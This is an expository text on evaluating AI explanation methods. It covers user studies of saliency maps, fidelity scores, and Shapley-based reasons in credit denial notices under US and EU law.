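Colin and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured understanding by forward simulation. Their participants studied 15 images in three sessions, each with the model's answer and, in most groups, an attribution map. After each session they predicted the model's answers for seven new images. These came without maps, because a map could give away the answer without teaching anyone how the model works. The *utility* of a method is

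utility = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps.

The tasks were to predict how models would classify huskies and wolves, two families of leaves, and two species of fox. For the animals, the model was wrong on half the images, so people couldn't succeed by identifying the animal themselves. The table gives the average accuracy over the three sessions for some of the groups.

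| Training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Maps unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM's utility on huskies and wolves is 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34, a large effect, and the results with unrelated maps show that the benefit didn't come merely from having something to look at. On foxes, none of the six methods tested helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map shows where a model looks but not what it responds to there. If a map highlights snow, people can tell what the model is using, but if it highlights an ear, they can't tell whether the ear's shape, size or colour mattered. In support of this, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The explanation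 is reasonable, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

Earlier experiments had similar results. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used attribution maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, and about as confident when wrong as when right. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that maps helped people notice some of the features a network responds to, but helped them very little in predicting its answers to new images.

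These studies compare methods that differ in many ways. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied only the accuracy of the explanation. They showed 200 people jagged curves. A simulated classifier put each curve in class A if one particular section contained a peak and in class B if it contained a valley. The curves were full of similar bumps, so people needed the explanation's highlighting to find the right section. Depending on the group, the highlighting covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that section. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more.

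| Overlap with the true section | Average accuracy | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 70% overlap, people were close to guessing, and a further fall to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with a perfect explanation, only 23 of the 51 people in that group predicted at least 80% of the test curves correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule.

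People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect explanations. People's ratings of their understanding were related to their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and even then not strongly.

### Do the scores predict who will be helped?

So far, neither fidelity scores nor agreement with human annotations reliably predicts which explanations lead to better decisions. Nguyen and colleagues tested three scores that compare an attribution map with a box that people drew around the object. Across individual images, the scores' correlations with participants' accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. The test used only photographs that the network had labelled correctly, so accepting the label was always right. It therefore can't show whether maps with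 high scores help people catch errors.

Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with Deletion, a perturbation test that removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the model's score. Methods that did well on it were no more useful to people than methods that scored poorly, and perhaps slightly less useful. The comparison rests on six methods and three tasks, and no method helped people with one of those tasks.

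Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared trust, ability and automatic scores. They asked 166 people to estimate a network's accuracy on each of 12 kinds of object from three example maps per kind. Each person saw maps from only one method.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
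| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Deletion (low is good) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Attribution inside the object's box (high is good) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven automatic scores, including the two in the table, but people made better estimates with Grad-CAM. Stated trust was about the same for all three methods. A developer who chose by Deletion, overlap with the object or stated trust would not have chosen Grad-CAM, the most helpful method, although its advantage was only two or three points.

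Results within a single method were more mixed. People's estimates tended to be better when maps had better Deletion scores for guided backpropagation and LIME, and when maps had more attribution inside the box for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. For several other scores, better values accompanied worse estimates. All these relationships are based on the same 12 kinds of object, so one or two unusual kinds could have produced them.

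The experiment by Baer and colleagues suggests why such comparisons find so little. Large errors in an explanation clearly hurt, but the effect of a smaller error was uncertain even with about 50 people in each group, and competing methods may differ by no more than a smaller error. The experiment can't settle which family of scores matters more, because the simulated classifier was always right, so the highlighted section was both what the model used and what determined the true class. They propose varying the two separately.

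Another possible reason is that some decisions leave little to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite a meta-analysis in which explanations brought no significant gain in AI-assisted decisions, and propose calculating the possible gain before recruiting anyone. Let R be the average result of the best possible decisions with given information. An explanation computed from the input and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already knows how inputs, predictions and outcomes go together:

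R(input, prediction, explanation) = R(input, prediction).

Any benefit must therefore come from helping real people use information they already have. The most they could gain is the difference between R with the input and R without any information about the case. For deciding whether to take a biopsy, based on hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated this difference at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what one could achieve without the patient's data. Where the difference is close to zero, even a perfectly faithful explanation can hardly improve decisions.

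This limit applies to someone who decides case after case and could in principle learn those frequencies. A regulator who must approve or reject an unfamiliar model doesn't know them, so an explanation can give her new information about what the model uses.

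## Which criterion fits which use?

A loan applicant rejected by a model has a narrower question than a regulator who must approve the model, and US law specifies part of what her explanation must contain. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, a lender that refuses credit must give its principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B, which implements the Act, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* is the official interpretation of the regulation's section on notices.

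According to this interpretation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must name the real reason even when the applicant can't see how that factor relates to repaying a loan, such as the age of a car in the CFPB's example. The rule therefore requires faithfulness, even when a less faithful explanation would be more plausible. Explanation B, which lists income band for a model that uses postcode, would break the rule however closely its surrogate fits.

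The interpretation otherwise requires little. A lender may list "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB sets no number of reasons, but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. It accepts various methods of choosing the reasons and describes two. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people at or slightly above the passing score, or with the average among all applicants, and name the factors on which she falls furthest short. This is simple arithmetic for a scorecard that adds up points, but if factors interact, a factor has no score of its own to compare.

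### Ranking reasons by Shapley value

Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo (2022) proposed a method for such models in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They work with the log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of default.

1. *Choose a reference.* Pick the values of an applicant whom the model would approve.
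2. *Measure the gap.* Subtract the reference's log-odds from those of the refused applicant.
3. *Divide the gap.* Switch the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, and average each factor's effect over all orders.
4. *Name the reasons.* Report the factors with the largest shares.

For three factors, the share of factor 1 is

E₁ = ⅓ [f(D,D,D) − f(A,D,D)] + ⅙ [f(D,A,D) − f(A,A,D)] + ⅙ [f(D,D,A) − f(A,D,A)] + ⅓ [f(D,A,A) − f(A,A,A)],

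where D marks a factor at the denied applicant's value and A marks one at the approved reference's value. Factor 1 switches last in two of the six orders and first in two others, which gives the weights of ⅓. The calculation needs the model's output for only eight combinations.

Nair and colleagues tried the method on simulated credit card data with ten features. The lender refused anyone with a default probability above 25%. The reference point had every feature at its 75th percentile and a default probability of 1.6%. For an applicant at 29.4%, the age of her oldest credit account made up 59.5% of the gap between her and the reference, and recent credit inquiries made up 31.2%. Several features measured nearly the same thing, so the researchers also merged the ten into five groups and switched each group as a whole. Account age then made up 59.4% of the gap and inquiries 36.2%.

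This applicant's log-odds are −0.88 and the approval line is at −1.10, so she missed approval by only 0.22. The method, however, divides up the 3.24 gap between her and the reference at −4.12, and 93% of that gap lies between the approval line and the reference. The result mostly explains why she isn't an excellent applicant, but she wants to know why the bank refused her.

### Three references for one applicant

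The choice of reference can change the reasons as well as the size of the gap. Suppose that a lender scores risk in log-odds, leaving out a constant, as

s = 4 × utilisation + missed payments + 2 × utilisation × short history,

and refuses anyone above 4.4. Utilisation is the share of her available credit that a borrower is using, and short history is 1 for a recent credit record and 0 for an older one. An applicant with a utilisation of 0.8, two missed payments and a short history scores 3.2 + 2 + 1.6 = 6.8.

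We can compare her with a strong applicant who has a utilisation of 0.2, no missed payments and a long history. In half of the orders, utilisation switches while the history is still long, and the score rises by 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. In the other half, the history is already short, and the score rises by 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. Utilisation's share is the average of the two, 3.0. The table adds two reference applicants who both score 4.2, just inside the line.

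| Reference | Utilisation, missed payments, history | Share of utilisation | Share of missed payments | Share of history | Two reasons named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.2, none, long | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | utilisation, missed payments |
| Borderline P | 0.7, none, short | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 | missed payments, utilisation |
| Borderline Q | 0.55, two, long | 1.25 | 0 | 1.35 | history, utilisation |

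The model and the applicant are the same in every row, and each row divides its gap correctly. But a different factor comes first with each reference, and a notice based on Q would not mention her missed payments. Averaging over several references makes the result depend less on any one person. With P and Q weighted equally, the shares are 1.0 for missed payments, 0.925 for utilisation and 0.675 for history. But a slightly different mix of borderline applicants would still change the order of the factors.

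In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) used simulated credit records to compare each refused applicant with 50 people just inside the approval line. They chose these people either at random or for their similarity to the applicant in the features the model uses. Switching between the two groups changed the leading reason for refusal for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of reference group mattered much more than the model's errors.

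Sudjianto and Burakov describe one applicant with a recent serious late payment and a utilisation of 53%. The random group's average utilisation was also 53%, so revolving credit, which includes utilisation, got an attribution of only −0.07, while late payments got 1.87. Everyone in the similar group had paid late at some time, and their average utilisation was 27%. Compared with that group, revolving credit had the largest attribution, 1.14, and late payments got 0.61. They picked this case because the change was unusually large.

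### What the notice's purposes settle

Shanklin and colleagues ask which choices in the Wells Fargo method can be justified by the law and the purposes of the notice. Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination, reasoning that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain themselves. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short so they could improve their position or correct errors.

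They conclude that the reference should be close to the approval line. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and one of the CFPB's two example methods uses applicants at or just above the passing mark. A borderline reference also shows an applicant what she needed to qualify. The method allows such a reference, although Nair and colleagues illustrate it with a much stronger one.

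The argument is convincing against the strong reference, but it gives no reason to prefer P over Q, or one of Sudjianto and Burakov's two groups over the other, because all of them are borderline. The CFPB's other example, the average of all applicants, doesn't require a borderline reference. Two lenders could therefore both have a good case that they comply and still send the same person different reasons.

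Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat interactions. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the credit bureau had recorded the utilisation wrongly, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

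Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would solve this problem but could miss the reasons for a penalty. Suppose the model adds a single penalty if an applicant has either of two faults, and she has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would treat each fault as having no effect. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement. They say that a bank using Shapley values has to justify letting a method that divides up joint effects decide which reasons an applicant sees.

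An accurate reason can also be easy to misread. The applicant with the late payment had a credit record more than 24 years old, and when she was compared with the random group, the record's age got the second-largest share, 0.40. Sudjianto and Burakov designed their simulated data so that a young record lowers the risk when utilisation is high. A notice that gave "length of credit history" as a reason would be correct, but she would probably conclude that her history was too short. Nair and colleagues prevent this by constraining the model so that a longer credit record can never raise the predicted risk. With six of the ten features constrained this way, their network ranked new customers by risk slightly better than an unconstrained one (0.797 against 0.787, where 0.5 is chance).

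### The rules in late 2026

The duty to give accurate reasons is still in force. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew its 2022 guidance that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official interpretation stayed the same. A CFPB rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 amended other parts of Regulation B, on disparate impact (a policy's unequal effect on different groups, whatever the lender intended), the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit that two organisations filed against these three changes on October 29. The lawsuit does not challenge the notice requirements.

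From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Under such a rule, the applicant with the wrongly recorded utilisation could find the error even if utilisation wasn't among the principal reasons given for her refusal.

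The EU AI Act of 2024 classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on such a system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 13 separately requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output.

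Neither article requires feature attribution or a test of faithfulness, and Article 86, unlike Regulation B, does not say that an explanation must accurately describe the factors scored. An unfaithful explanation could hardly be meaningful, but the text does not specify how to check for faithfulness. The system's role also includes whether a loan officer followed the score or overruled it, which no attribution shows. Regulation B deals with this by requiring the reasons to come from the stage that the applicant failed, whether that was the score or a person's judgement.

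### Four uses compared

Credit notices need faithfulness first, but other uses make different demands.

| Use | Main criterion | Other requirements | Most harmful error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a model | faithfulness | someone who can recognise a bad feature; new data for testing the repair | omitting a spurious feature that the model uses |
| Checking for prohibited features | faithfulness | a list of prohibited features and their proxies; direct queries; results by group | listing an acceptable feature in place of a prohibited one |
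| Advising someone how to change a decision | faithfulness, for changes the person can make | the cut-off; knowledge of which features change together | recommending a change that leaves the decision the same |
| Learning about the world | trustworthy features, meaning a real relation to the outcome | an accurate model; causal knowledge; an independent test | mistaking a useful input for a cause |

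A developer debugging a model needs to see which features it wrongly relies on, so an explainer that hides them fails at its main task. As Shanklin and colleagues note, an unfaithful explanation can also lead the developer to fix the wrong thing. Wrongly omitting a feature is much worse than wrongly highlighting one. If the explanation wrongly highlights a hospital tag, the developer can change the tag and see that the output stays the same, but if the explanation wrongly omits the tag, she may never run that test.

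The most relevant claim is usually that the prediction depends on the feature. Comprehensiveness tests this claim, provided that the developer also removes any other feature that carries the same information. Expert judgement is then used to evaluate the model, not the explainer.

**Prohibited features.** The legal standard determines what an auditor has to show. Regulation B still bans disparate treatment, or treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, and an auditor can test for this by querying the model directly. Testing for disparate impact requires comparing outcomes between groups, and even a perfectly faithful attribution can't replace that comparison. The CFPB will no longer use such statistical analyses under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).

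The Federal Reserve has also warned that the rent and employment records lenders use can act as proxies for unfair lending practices (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). A notice that lists "rental history" may describe the model accurately, but someone still has to decide whether the lender should rely on that feature.

A list of principal reasons is also too short to be a good check for prohibited features. A proxy with the fifth-largest share of the attribution would be missing from a list of four reasons, yet it could decide the result for anyone close to the cut-off. An auditor needs the complete attribution for many applicants or, better, direct tests of every feature on the prohibited list.

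**Advice.** An applicant may ask why the lender rejected her or what she can do to get the loan. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, treats these as separate questions in its credit example. The answers differ for the three-factor lender. Compared with borderline applicant P, the leading reason for her rejection is missed payments. Removing both missed payments would lower her score from 6.8 to 4.8, and a long history alone would lower it to 5.2, but the lender would still refuse her in either case. Reducing utilisation alone from 0.8 to 0.4 would lower her score to 4.4 and win approval, although utilisation ranks second against both borderline references.

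Good advice therefore has to be faithful to the model over the whole change from her present position to the cut-off. A gradient describes only a very small step, and a Shapley share compares her with somebody else. The adviser must also know what the applicant can change. She can pay down a debt this month, but she can lengthen her credit history only by waiting. Some features also change together. For example, paying down a card lowers both the balance and the utilisation. Nair and colleagues suggest choosing as the reference the nearest point on the approval line, or the nearest one she can reach by changing only certain features. They warn that the line is an estimate, so an applicant who aims exactly for it may miss.

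The lender also has an interest in trustworthy features here. If the model gives higher scores for something that has no effect on repayment, faithful advice helps applicants raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

**Learning about the world.** For a researcher who wants to know what predicts loan default, an explanation that is faithful to one bank's model is useful only to the extent that the model is right. Even an exact explanation of the model may credit a suppressor variable. Sudjianto and Burakov separate explaining the model from learning about default by measuring how much a feature adds to what can be learned about default from the rest of the record.

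Suppose 10% of people with a given record default, and learning one applicant's credit card use raises her estimated risk to 20%. Her odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, so her card use adds ln(2.25) = 0.81 of information. For refused applicants in the simulation, revolving credit's average share in the score gap was 0.42, but it added only 0.19 of information once the rest of the record was known. Someone who took the share as a measure of added information would have estimated about twice the correct amount.

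Late payments predict default, but if a record contains the same late payment twice, the measure gives both copies zero because each adds nothing once the other is known. The measure also covers only what a lender learns from observing a feature. Whether borrowers would be less likely to default if they used less credit is a causal question, which needs an experiment or causal knowledge from outside the data.

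### What to report with a score

A faithfulness score of 0.9 means little to a reader who doesn't know what the test changed and what it compared. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of this disagreement to choices that users rarely see, and in July 2026 proposed a ten-item reporting checklist to bring them into the open. It asks studies to state five mathematical choices, where they apply:

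- the *value function*, or what it means for a feature to be absent;
- the *reference* with which the method compares the input;
- the *path* from the reference to the input, for methods such as integrated gradients that add up slopes along the way;
- the *perturbation distribution*, which determines what counts as a nearby case for methods such as LIME;
- the *conservation rule*, or what quantity a method such as layer-wise relevance propagation passes back through a network.

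These choices define an attribution, but interpreting a score also requires knowing which claim is being tested. Shanklin and colleagues recommend that evaluators report the claim, the comparisons and how they combined them, and justify these for the intended use. If the evaluation also covers whether the features are trustworthy, evaluators also have to name the standard they used, because no mathematical property of the method supplies one. For the three-factor lender, a usable statement might look like this.

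| Item | Example | What could change otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The two named factors have the largest Shapley shares of the gap in log-odds | A test of single corrections would put utilisation first |
| Reference | The average over 50 randomly chosen applicants who score between 4.1 and 4.4 | A strong applicant or a more similar group could give other reasons |
| Perturbation | Replace whole factors with the reference's values, in every order | Replacing one field at a time could create impossible records, such as a balance that doesn't match the utilisation |
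| Standard for trustworthy features | No characteristic that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects; more missed payments never lower the risk | A panel of loan officers might also object to short history |

The first three items let another evaluator repeat the calculation and check how much the reasons depend on the reference. The last item lets an applicant or a regulator disagree with the standard without disputing the numbers.
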